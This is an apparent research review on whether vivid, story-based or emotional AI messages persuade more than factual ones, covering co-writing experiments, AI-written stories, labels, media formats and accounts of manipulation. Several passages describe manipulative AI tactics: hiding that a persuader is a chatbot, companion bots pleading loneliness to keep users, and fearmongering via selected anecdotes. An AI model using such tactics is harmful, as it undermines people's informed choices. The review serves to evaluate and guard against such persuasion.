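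All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly the best. The researchers had checked that the quality of the arguments was similar across approaches, so GPT-4's delivery seemed to matter little when the arguments stayed much the same. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. A 2-point difference is nearly as large as the information prompt's advantage in the 2025 study, and a useful effect of vividness could be much smaller. Also, none of the four approaches was designed to be more vivid or emotional than the others.

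It is also hard to know what an AI system does when asked to be emotional. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) analysed the wording that 12 models produced for emotional and rational prompts, using a program that calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to categories such as sadness, anger or insight.

The emotional prompts led to more emotional words, but also to more words that express insight and certainty, which the researchers had treated as signs of rational persuasion. The rational prompts led to angrier wording than the emotional ones. Even in the texts with the most anxious wording, only about one word in 200 expressed anxiety. Comparing "emotional" with "rational" prompts may therefore not cleanly separate emotion from reason.

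Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues didn't test whether any of the texts changed minds. Word counts like theirs would also miss much of what makes writing vivid. For example, "The folder with your passport in it is floating past the fridge" is vivid but contains no emotional words.

People's opinions of what persuades them are no better a guide. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants debated with an AI system, and those whose opinions shifted rated its personal stories as its most persuasive strategy. But their opinions had changed most often, 83% of the time, when the system pointed them to real organizations or sources. The researchers left out everyone who hadn't changed their mind, and the system chose its own strategies, so the result can't show that sources caused the changes. It resembles the earlier experiments in which people judged vivid messages more persuasive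 without being more persuaded by them.

### Why vividness could still matter

Someone who thinks vividness matters could first reply that a model prompted to tell stories may not tell an absorbing one. In the 2025 study, the storytelling prompt told the model to begin with a brief story about somebody it had supposedly spoken to online, then add emotional details, invite the participant to share their own experiences and work in relevant facts. A short anecdote about an unnamed stranger is very different from the nine-page murder story that Green and Brock's students read.

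To check whether the models had followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a random sample of 1,000 conversations on how much each one used every strategy. The storytelling conversations scored higher on storytelling than on any other strategy. The researchers warn against relying too much on one AI system's judgement of another, but the models probably did tell stories. It is less clear whether the stories were good. Participants rated how enjoyable the conversation was, how much they had learned, how strong the arguments were and how well understood they felt, but the researchers didn't ask them what they had pictured or whether they had been absorbed.

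So the data can rule out that the models ignored the prompt, but not that their stories were dull. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that strategies such as storytelling might work better for people than for AI systems, perhaps because AI systems seem less empathic. They say their results show only that these models used such strategies less effectively, not that the strategies are weaker in general.

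A second reply is that the researchers counted claims but not vivid details, so they couldn't compare the two. If a model that makes more claims also gives more examples and describes more scenes, any persuasion due to the examples and scenes will look like an effect of the claims. The 89% figure doesn't rule this out. It comes from 13 groups, and anything else that rose and fell with the number of claims would have predicted persuasion almost as well.

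The researchers could partly test this reply with existing data. They could have people rate the stored conversations for concreteness and imagery, then see whether those ratings predict persuasion among conversations with similar numbers of claims. A positive result wouldn't prove that vividness caused the persuasion, since models might write more vividly for people who were already interested. Establishing the cause would take an experiment comparing vivid and plain messages matched for claims. Results from the reward model and the coached debaters both suggest that something besides the number of claims affects persuasion, but there is no evidence yet that it is vividness.

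Facts can also be vivid. "Within an hour the water can rise above the electrical sockets" is a claim that can be checked and is easy to picture. The information prompt included instructions to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, but also to use analogies to make abstract ideas concrete. It may have made the models' messages more vivid as well as more informative. If so, comparing information with storytelling did not compare plain messages with vivid ones. This is plausible but conjecture, because many of the models' facts may have been dry statistics, and nobody has rated how vivid they were.

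Some researchers have started to use AI systems to change a message's emotional force while keeping its argument the same. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models rewrote fallacious arguments using loaded words, vivid language, imagery or storytelling, and annotators checked that the reasoning hadn't changed. People were worse at spotting the fallacies in the emotional versions. This is better evidence about wording than any of the studies of prompts, because the reasoning stayed the same. But the study doesn't separate vividness from emotion, and people can miss a fallacy without being persuaded by it.

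*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses a similar method and suggests that language models cannot fully replace people in such tests. The models' judgements of how convincing the arguments were broadly reproduced human patterns, but did not capture subtler effects of emotion on individual judgements.

The last reply is that the studies may favour facts because they measure policy opinions among people who are paid to take part. The petition experiments tested part of this, and the information prompt lost its advantage when the outcome was an action rather than an opinion. Other parts remain untested. A question about tax or transport policy invites facts, while someone deciding whether to trust a new friend or leave a partner may respond more to feelings. Most of the evidence also comes from Britain and the United States, both individualist countries, where Ng and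 colleagues' results suggest emotion would have little benefit.

Payment matters because it makes participants more attentive. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. If a good story keeps people talking to a chatbot when they are free to leave, it might persuade them more in ordinary life than in an experiment. That is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to reconcile with Frey and Eagly's experiments, in which vivid wording was less persuasive than plain wording among listeners who were free to let their minds wander.

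## What happens when AI makes people picture or feel a situation?

AI systems can make a distant risk feel close to people's own lives. In one experiment, this came with a large rise in support for policies against the risk, but in a similar experiment on another topic, support barely changed. Stories that AI systems write on their own seem to absorb readers about as much as human stories do, or slightly less. There is less evidence about AI-generated voices and pictures, and so far neither looks especially powerful.

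### Writing a story about your own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, a program that helps people write about how an event would affect them. It follows advice from research on narrative transportation, such as starting from the person's own routine and making each event lead to the next.

The person first fills in a form about their life. Four AI agents, which are language models with separate instructions, then help the person write a story about the event. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event first affects the person. The Predictor forecasts the consequences for them, and the Storyteller turns both into a short plot. The person sees only the opening and continues writing from there. When they pause mid-sentence, the Autocompleter uses the plot to suggest the next few words, which they can accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on.

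In the science-funding experiment, a story might begin with someone with a heart condition calling to book a cardiologist. The scheduler tells them the wait is 14 months, because the hospital has lost a federal training grant and now trains 12 specialists a year instead of 20. The story then follows their worsening symptoms, perhaps until climbing the stairs exhausts them.

The program supplies concrete detail but very little emotion. In early trials, people objected when it described their feelings for them, for instance by finishing "I was..." with a feeling they didn't have. The researchers therefore instructed it to describe actions and surroundings and leave feelings to the person. They later compared the program's text with what people wrote. The program's text was full of nouns and physical settings, such as the street and the kitchen, while people wrote more about worry and panic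 and used "I" more often. An evaluator who searched the program's suggestions for emotional language would find little, even if the finished story was emotional.

People accepted about one in six of the 23,496 suggestions. Those who accepted more didn't feel closer to the issue or support the policy more. The researchers didn't control how many suggestions people accepted, so this doesn't show that the suggestions were useless. The opening and the act of writing may have mattered more than the suggestions.

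### Closeness rose more reliably than support

The researchers ran two experiments in the United States, one on science funding in April 2026 (1,007 people) and one on cyberattacks against satellites in August 2026 (894 people). They randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks. Some spent six or seven minutes writing about the issue with the As-If Machine. Others read an expert-written story. The rest used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or living in a world where sounds turn into colours.

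Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt, using statements such as "Levels of scientific funding feel relevant to my life", and answered questions about policy. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the co-writers scored than each of the other groups.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
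| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness were almost the same for both topics. They came mostly from the lower end of the scale, so the program seems to have mainly affected people who would otherwise have thought the issue had little to do with them.

The evidence for increased support is weaker. For science funding, the rise of 0.10 over unrelated writing could be due to chance. The rise of 0.16 over the expert story is also less impressive than it looks, because people who read that story supported science funding no more than people who wrote about celebrities. The expert story also described a scientific success, the girl cured of cancer, rather than funding cuts.

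The satellite experiment is a fairer comparison, because co-writers and readers of the expert story both considered how an attack would disrupt everyday life. Co-writers rated the importance of satellite security to them at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for readers of the expert story and 69 for the unrelated writers. The comparison was still not claim-matched, because co-writing also gave people new information about their own lives. About a third of the co-writers' comments on what had worked were about discovering how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card, and one person realized that never carrying cash was a bad habit. These discoveries gave people something to picture, but they were also a reasonable ground for caring more about satellites.

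The researchers tested the program as a whole, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from the personal details, the opening scene or the writing. Testing a version that gave people the same facts about their own lives in a plain list would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of vividness.

### Why the topic mattered

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that closeness changes opinions most when people haven't yet made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views on science funding (3.9%, against 0.7% for satellite security), and participants were twice as likely to mention already having a view on it.

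Results within the science experiment fit this explanation. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the program raised closeness by 0.55 SDs and support by 0.32 SDs, compared with the expert story. Among those who said they knew more, it raised closeness by only 0.16 SDs and left support unchanged. The satellite experiment showed a similar pattern, though the difference between the groups was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

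The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign people to have firm or loose opinions, and the second experiment also used a newer model, a longer opening and different policy questions. The researchers checked several of these differences and found little sign that they mattered. If familiarity does matter, a test on well-known political issues could underestimate how far the same technique would move people on a new or obscure one.

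### Closeness, absorption and emotion

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the program's effect on support came through changes in closeness and transportation. They pooled both experiments and compared co-writers with readers of the expert stories.

The method estimates how much of the program's effect runs through each path by multiplying the associations along it. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.37 SDs, and people who were 1 SD higher on closeness were 0.42 SDs higher on support, after adjusting for transportation (how absorbed people were). The product is about 0.15 SDs of extra support through closeness alone. A longer path, in which closeness increases transportation and transportation increases support, adds 0.05 SDs. Transportation alone adds almost nothing, because co-writers were no more absorbed than their greater closeness would predict. Together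 these paths account for 59% of the program's effect on support.

If this is right, feeling that an issue affects your own life matters more than being absorbed in a story about it (transportation), and an evaluator who measured only transportation would miss most of the effect.

The analysis doesn't prove that closeness caused the change in support. The researchers randomly assigned the task, not the feeling of closeness, and measured closeness, transportation and support in the same session. Someone who came to support the policy for another reason might then have described it as relevant to her life. A third factor, such as worry about one's health, could raise both. The researchers calculated that such a factor would have to be fairly strong to account for the indirect effect, especially in the satellite experiment, but they couldn't rule one out.

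The order of the chain is also an assumption. The researchers put closeness before transportation partly because earlier studies had, and partly because the data fit that order better than the reverse. The two measures also overlap, since both partly measure mental imagery. One closeness question asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them, and a transportation question asked whether they could picture themselves in the scene. The satellite experiment's measure of support included the issue's personal importance, which is hard to distinguish from its relevance to one's life.

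The science experiment gives another reason for doubt. Compared with unrelated writing, co-writing raised closeness by 0.80 SDs. Given how strongly closeness and support were correlated, support should have risen by about 0.33 SDs, but it rose by only 0.10. Closeness may affect support less than the correlation suggests, or something else about the task may have lowered support, such as irritation at a story that seemed far-fetched.

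Emotion followed a different pattern from closeness. In the science experiment, the story of the girl with cancer moved people more than co-writing about their own delayed appointment did (4.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but the co-writers felt closer to the issue and were slightly more supportive. In the satellite experiment, the co-writers were more moved (4.1 against 3.7). So a story can move people without making them feel that an issue concerns them. An evaluator who asked only about emotion would have wrongly expected the girl's story to win more support for science funding.

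### Where the program failed, and how someone could misuse it

The researchers also asked co-writers what hadn't worked. Their answers are observations, not experimental results, and the percentages below cover only people who made a substantive complaint (133 in the first experiment and 78 in the second).

Specific details helped some people and put off others. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. Some thought nobody would wait that long with cancer, and others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 37% of complaints were that the story was implausible. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet support rose more in that experiment, so disbelief among some participants didn't stop the program from working on average.

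Personal stories could also draw attention away from policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of complaints came from people who had thought about their own predicament instead of funding policy. In the satellite experiment, 17% of complaints were that the story never explained how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. A person might finish such a story afraid of an attack but no clearer about what the government should do.

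Many people also disliked the suggestions themselves, which interrupted their writing, repeated the scenario or got details of their lives wrong. One suggestion described a participant calling an aunt who had died. More personal information doesn't necessarily make a story more convincing, because people notice mistakes about their own lives.

Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the program to make a real or invented danger feel personally relevant. They think it is less risky than AI content that people only read, because participants write their own stories and can reject any suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario in advance, but acknowledge that someone else could skip this step, choose the scenario, and decide how strongly the program steers people towards it.

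Taking part probably doesn't protect people much. The researchers cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant's covertly biased suggestions shifted the views of people who were writing their own text. In the researchers' own data, people's sense of control over the story was unrelated to their support for the policy. In the Arizona cable television study, asking residents to imagine themselves as customers sold more subscriptions than describing the benefits did. People may examine a claim less closely when they feel they thought of it themselves.

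The effects might also be brief. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so it isn't known whether people still cared about satellites a week later. They also didn't record behaviour.

### Stories written by AI

Chatbots usually write whole stories themselves instead of helping someone else write one. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, write its own versions of human-written stories that other researchers had used in persuasion studies. In three experiments, the AI versions usually absorbed and persuaded readers as much as the originals did.

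The results don't fully fit the theory that absorption persuades by reducing counterarguing. Chu and Liu found that readers raised fewer objections to the AI versions in two of the three experiments, but weren't more absorbed by them in any. In the other experiment, readers were less absorbed by the AI versions and raised about as many objections. The researchers suggest that AI stories seem true to life because they are fluent and logically coherent. If so, a story can avoid objections simply by containing little that seems unrealistic. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that AI is good at writing coherently but weaker than people at writing engaging stories.

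Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) used many more stories in *I, ChatGPT*. They asked 100 students in Germany to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, and gave ChatGPT the same 100 tasks. They then randomly assigned each of 380 people one of the 200 stories to read, without saying who had written it. Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing, rating them 4.90 on a seven-point scale against 4.65 for ChatGPT's (a difference of 0.21 SDs). They found both kinds equally enjoyable, original and thought-provoking, and couldn't reliably tell which were which.

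Point of view may explain the difference. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Appel and colleagues estimate that the students' greater use of personal pronouns explains most of the gap in absorption. Words for seeing, hearing and feeling were about equally common in both, so ChatGPT's stories don't seem to have lacked sensory language. But the researchers didn't assign pronouns at random, and first-person stories differ from third-person ones in more than their pronouns. If they are right about the cause, users can easily fix the problem by asking for a story in the first person.

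These experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The German stories came from GPT-3.5 in September 2023. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared short passages without knowing who wrote them, and preferred those by models trained on authors' books to those by expert writers. They judged writing quality and style, and a well-written 450-word passage may not be absorbing. Still, current models may no longer be worse storytellers than students.

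### What people think they are reading

Telling readers that AI wrote a story may affect how absorbing they find it more than whether AI actually wrote it. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which readers found the same stories about 0.45 SDs less absorbing when they believed AI had written them. That is twice the difference Appel and colleagues found between real AI stories and students' stories. Labeling a story as AI-written had less effect for science fiction. Chu and Liu also found that an AI label made stories less absorbing, prompted more objections and left readers less convinced of what the stories implied.

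Other studies found the same prejudice in how much people enjoy writing and how they judge its quality. Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults and found that a bot's script engaged people emotionally as much as a human's, but that people enjoyed scripts more when they thought a person had written them (summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*). Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports research in which this bias was very hard to overcome.

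AI labels may weaken arguments less than they weaken stories. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on messages about public policy and found that the messages persuaded people just as well with the label. The experiment had 1,601 participants and covered four issues, including geoengineering and imported medicines, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Readers can check an argument whoever wrote it, but a story about illness or grief may move them less if its author has never been ill or lost anyone.

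That contrast comes from separate experiments with different topics and outcomes, so it needs a direct test. If it holds, it could help explain why storytelling did no better than the basic prompt in the 2025 study of eight strategies. Knowing that the speaker is a chatbot would make a story less persuasive, but not a list of facts. A persuader could avoid this effect by hiding that the speaker is a chatbot, so an experiment in which everyone knew they were talking to AI would underestimate the danger.

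People also suspect AI when a text has no label. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment with AI-written stories that presented people's views and experiences of a civic issue. The form of the story affected some measures of how readers felt towards the person in it. But 48% of those who read stories mixing opinion and experience suspected AI, compared with 33% for opinion alone and 28% for a control text that AI hadn't written. Several participants were upset to learn that AI had written the stories. The researchers think suspicion may be one reason the mixed stories didn't inspire the trust they had expected.

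### Video and voice

Video shows viewers what readers have to imagine. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two experiments from 2021 in which Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two formats, with 7,609 Americans taking part. In the first, participants watched political adverts, read transcripts of them or saw nothing. The second used popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. People were somewhat more likely to believe that events had happened when they saw them on video, but video's advantage over text in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

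The researchers call this advantage minimal, and it was small in absolute terms. But they also found that the gap between video and text was as large as the gap between text and nothing, so video had about twice the effect of text. A company that tested only its model's text could therefore underestimate the effect of a video of the same script by half, although both effects might be small.

The comparison is close to claim-matched because the words were the same, but pictures can add claims. For example, an advert might show a boarded-up factory that the script never mentions. Video also adds faces, voices and music, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of imagery. They also required everyone to look at what they were given. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that video might attract more attention than text as people scroll through a news feed, and so persuade more people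 even if it persuaded each of them no better.

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that people can tell real political speeches from fabricated ones more easily on video than in transcripts. Better video generators may since have removed some of the clues people relied on. The researchers also stress that telling whether a speech is real, believing it, and changing one's mind about a policy are different things.

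*AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) compared an artificial voice with a human one in messages correcting myths about Covid-19 vaccines. The human voice seemed more credible and influenced attitudes more, and its advantage was greatest when the message told a story. Credibility didn't explain the larger advantage for stories. Perhaps the artificial voice lacked the timing and feeling that a story needs, in which case the result may not apply to newer voices. The study compared two voices, so it can't show whether an AI voice persuades more than the same words on a screen.

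### Images and emotional language in conversations

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, tested emotional language and images together. They asked 344 people to talk to a chatbot raising money for an animal charity. Beforehand, some saw a happy AI-generated picture related to the cause, some saw a distressing one, and the rest saw none. The chatbot then used either optimistic or pessimistic language. At the end, participants chose the size of an imaginary donation.

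People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, thought it more competent and felt closer to it, but did not give more. People who saw no picture gave more and felt more empathy than those who saw one. No combination of picture and tone worked especially well.

One explanation is that people recognized the pictures as an attempt to work on their feelings and resisted. Another is that the picture replaced whatever they would have imagined, which might have moved them more. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. With about 170 people talking to each chatbot, it also had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in donations, so Genç and colleagues may have missed a modest effect of the chatbot's tone. And since the picture came before the conversation, a chatbot that sent one at the right moment during the conversation might do better.

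Large collections of persuasive images now exist, but they record only what people say about the images. For *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 28,454 pictures, from an image generator and a web search, that encourage behaviour such as doing yoga or giving up smoking. The researchers asked 2,521 people in South Korea to rate how strongly each picture motivated them, from 0 to 10, and collected information about their personalities and values. They then used the data to develop systems that generate persuasive images for particular people and predict how well the images will work.

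The average rating was 4.65, but ratings varied with the behaviour. The highest, 8.19, went to a message about slowing down near pedestrians, something most people already accept they should do and can do easily. A rating may therefore reflect the advice as much as the picture. As with ratings of vivid messages, a high rating doesn't show that a picture changes what people do.

### Role-play and companionship outside experiments

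People often use chatbots for immersive fiction when no one is trying to persuade them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examines more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset and finds that more than a third involved some kind of fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. These users may not be typical, because they had allowed researchers to publish their conversations.

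This observational evidence describes what people do, but without a control group it cannot show whether the fiction changed them. Like users of the As-If Machine, people in a role-play help to write the story and may put their own feelings into it. But a role-play can continue for months, on a subject the person chose and with a character they have grown fond of. Its effects are hard to predict from six minutes of writing about a medical appointment.

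Genç and colleagues retell an anecdote about a more serious decision, which the head of a veterinary chatbot company told at a conference to show how human the chatbot seemed. A woman consulted the chatbot about her elderly, ailing dog. It recommended putting the dog down and listed nearby clinics, and when she hesitated over the cost, it listed shelters that would do it for free. She later thanked the chatbot for its support. We can't tell from one anecdote whether the advice was bad or what she would have done otherwise. But her decision was very different from rating a policy from 0 to 100, and an opinion scale would not have measured the effect of the chatbot's warmth on it, if there was one.

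Companion chatbots could have a similar effect on smaller decisions, such as whether to end a conversation. A chatbot that says it will be lonely without the user gives almost no information about the world, and the user's opinions might not change. To test whether the appeal works, researchers would have to randomly assign users to receive either the appeal or a simple goodbye, then compare how long each group stays.

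## When does vivid persuasion become manipulation?

Even if an experiment shows that a vivid message persuades people, an evaluator has to decide whether to report that as a fault. A doctor who describes what a stroke feels like so that a patient keeps taking his tablets is probably just communicating well. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions classify vivid messages differently. It helps to ask whether a message changed how much someone cares about an outcome or how likely they think it is, though the two are harder to separate than they look.

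Take an imaginary case. A woman asks a chatbot whether to start a new tablet that prevents migraines. One in 10,000 people who take it develop permanent tinnitus, or ringing in the ears. The chatbot gives her that figure and adds:

> Leah began hearing a thin whine on the fourth day, like a kettle in the next room. Six years later it has never stopped, and she sleeps with the radio on.

Leah is real and every detail is true. The woman decides against the tablet. Did the chatbot manipulate her?

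### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) argues that a common definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reason, is too strict, since even guilt trips and gaslighting don't bypass reasoning completely. Hypnosis and subliminal adverts would meet that definition if they worked as well as people imagine. The chatbot's story would not, because the woman read it and thought about it.

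A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. The whining kettle might then be manipulative, but so might graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, or the Golden Rule, which involves imagining how it would feel to be treated as we treat others. Few people would call the last two manipulation. A defender could reply that feelings are part of good reasoning. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which appeals to feeling are manipulative.

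The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's mental states fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. On this account, vividness most clearly goes wrong when it misdirects attention. Suppose the tablet would spare the woman 50 days of migraine a year, but she spends the whole evening thinking about Leah. Even if all her beliefs are true, she isn't attending to what matters most for her choice.

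Philosophers use different standards for how much attention is too much. Noggle (1996) relies on the manipulator's own view of what is appropriate, while others prefer an objective standard. Noggle's standard is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody can easily establish what it considers appropriate, or whether it considers anything at all.

In 2025 Noggle widened the account to treat manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement. If the woman still thinks the tablet is worth the risk but is too frightened to swallow it, she has made that kind of mistake. Noggle uses this idea to explain why nagging and peer pressure are manipulative, though critics doubt that such pressure always works by making people act against their better judgement.

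Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which usually exploits some weakness in how people decide. They object that leading someone into a bad decision isn't enough to count as manipulation. If your friends openly tempt you with martinis when you shouldn't drink, they haven't manipulated you, because you can see what they are doing and weigh it up. But they have if they secretly arrange for you to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, even if you then make a better decision.

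They don't consider graphic warnings on cigarette packets a hidden influence, because most people can tell why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

By this standard, Leah's story is acceptable if it is the warning it appears to be. It would be manipulation if the chatbot's owner sold a rival tablet and concealed this, but the bare statistic would be too if the chatbot gave it for the same reason. The vivid wording itself makes little difference. It could matter if the system had picked Leah out of dozens of patients because her story put the most people off. The woman can see details such as the kettle, but neither she nor an evaluator who reads only the conversation can see how the story was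 chosen.

Guilt trips and nagging are an obvious difficulty for this account because they are rarely hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to open pressure either could not resist it, in which case it was coercion, or acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

They also require the manipulator to intend the influence to be hidden, but an AI system that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the ones that work could end up with manipulative ones that nobody chose. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, handles this case better. For Klenk, a manipulator is careless about whether a method shows people good reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. A developer who rewards a system only for changing minds is careless in this way.

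### What vividness can get right

The best defence of Leah's story is that the woman learns something from it. If she has never had tinnitus, she can learn from the statistic how likely it is, but almost nothing about what it is like. She could easily skim past the word and give a lifelong condition no weight. The kettle and the radio help her imagine living with it, which she needs to do to make a sensible choice.

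In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They cite research by Li and Hsee (2019) in which advice to "be rational" could steer people away from the choices that would serve them best. They also argue that giving people reasons in technical language they can't understand isn't rational persuasion and comes closer to disguised manipulation. A drug company could therefore mislead patients with an accurate but dull leaflet full of medical terms.

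Some people go further and argue that no choice of wording can be manipulative, because every description of a risk has to use some wording. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, and a surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

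### When a scene replaces evidence

Suppose someone asks the woman the next day how many of every 10,000 users develop tinnitus, and she says 50. Nothing in Leah's story supports that number, because the chatbot had already told the woman the rate, and the rate includes Leah's case.

The availability heuristic may explain the woman's answer, since Leah comes to mind so easily. Susser and colleagues note that manipulators can exploit this heuristic without lying, by reminding people of something true but unimportant. Picturing tinnitus may also have made it seem likelier, as picturing a candidate's victory did in the election experiment. The woman now has a false belief about the risk, though the chatbot said nothing false.

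### Caring more and believing likelier

Noggle's separate ideals for beliefs and emotions suggest a way to test for the difference. In the simplest model of a decision, the weight a person gives to a risk is its probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be:

weight = probability × badness

Suppose the woman starts with the correct probability, 1 in 10,000, and rates tinnitus at 20 on a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 100 (the worst thing she can imagine). Multiplying the two gives a weight of 0.002. If Leah's story raises her rating to 60, the weight triples to 0.006. The weight also triples if her rating stays at 20 but the story raises her probability estimate to 3 in 10,000.

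Either change gives her the same reason to refuse the tablet, so an evaluator who recorded only her decision couldn't tell which had occurred. The evaluator could tell by asking her how many people in 10,000 get tinnitus and, separately, how bad it would be.

People's estimates of a risk can be checked against the true rate. If a story moves their estimates further from that rate, the evaluator has found a fault worth reporting, whatever the system intended. If it moves them closer, as it might when people had assumed the risk was zero, the story has helped. The evaluator should therefore measure how accurate the estimates are, not just whether they rose. If estimates stay accurate and only ratings of how bad the outcome would be rise, the story is more likely to be ordinary good communication than manipulation.

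That presumption can fail, because how bad an outcome is depends partly on facts. Suppose most people who get tinnitus from the tablet barely notice it after a year, but Leah is one of the few whose case is severe. The woman might know the overall rate of tinnitus and still be wrong about her chance of a case like Leah's. Her rating of 60 would then rest on a mistake about probability. To catch this, an evaluator would have to ask her how likely a severe case is and know the true figure.

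Misplaced attention is harder to detect. The woman could give sensible answers to both questions and still ignore the migraines when she decides. The answers may also be unreliable. A frightened person might name a high number to express her fear, and someone else might repeat "1 in 10,000" without believing it.

Moral questions may have no correct answer to compare a person's views with. If a story about a caged hen makes someone care more about hens, an evaluator can check whether the story is true and typical, but can't use statistics to determine how much the person ought to care. Calling the change a fault would be a moral judgement that an experiment can't settle.

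### Vividness in a map of manipulative mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, define manipulation in a way that evaluators can apply more directly. In their definition, a manipulative output is likely to influence someone, exploits biases or misrepresents information to do so, and is likely to damage the person's independence or the quality of their decisions. They distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion, such as lost autonomy, from harm caused by its outcome. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm, as when sound advice about a nutritious meal hurts a child with an unknown allergy.

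They then sort persuasion into six mechanisms and rank them by how likely each is to cause process harm. A vivid story can fall under any of the six, depending on how a system uses it, though vividness is not itself one of them. The last column of the table applies their categories to the migraine tablet.

| Mechanism | Risk of process harm | When Leah's story would fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | The chatbot made Leah up |
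| Manipulative strategies | Higher | It presents her case as typical |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | It claims to be frightened by her story |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | It pretends to share the woman's love of quiet |
| Alteration of choice environment | Intermediate | It leaves out the tablet's benefits |
| Personalisation | Lower | It picks Leah because both women are musicians |

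The entry for manipulative strategies is a form of fearmongering, which El-Sayed and colleagues say includes treating isolated incidents as trends. Most of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues later counted in Gemini's messages are also manipulative strategies. The entry for deception is realistic too, because the storytelling prompt in the 2025 study includes supposed online acquaintances.

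El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking has no separate row for vividness, but it would probably belong next to personalisation. They rank personalisation lowest because it does little harm by itself and can support a sound argument, but they warn that it makes other tactics, such as fearmongering, more effective. Vividness could well do the same. They describe a 2018 study by Antonetti and colleagues in which guilt appeals with pictures kept people persuaded for longer than guilt appeals in text alone. El-Sayed and colleagues leave combinations such as images with emotional appeals to later work, and they admit that the ranking is "not an exact science".

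### What EU law forbids

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is much narrower than any of these accounts. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
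3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added the other two kinds and extended the ban to unintended effects, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

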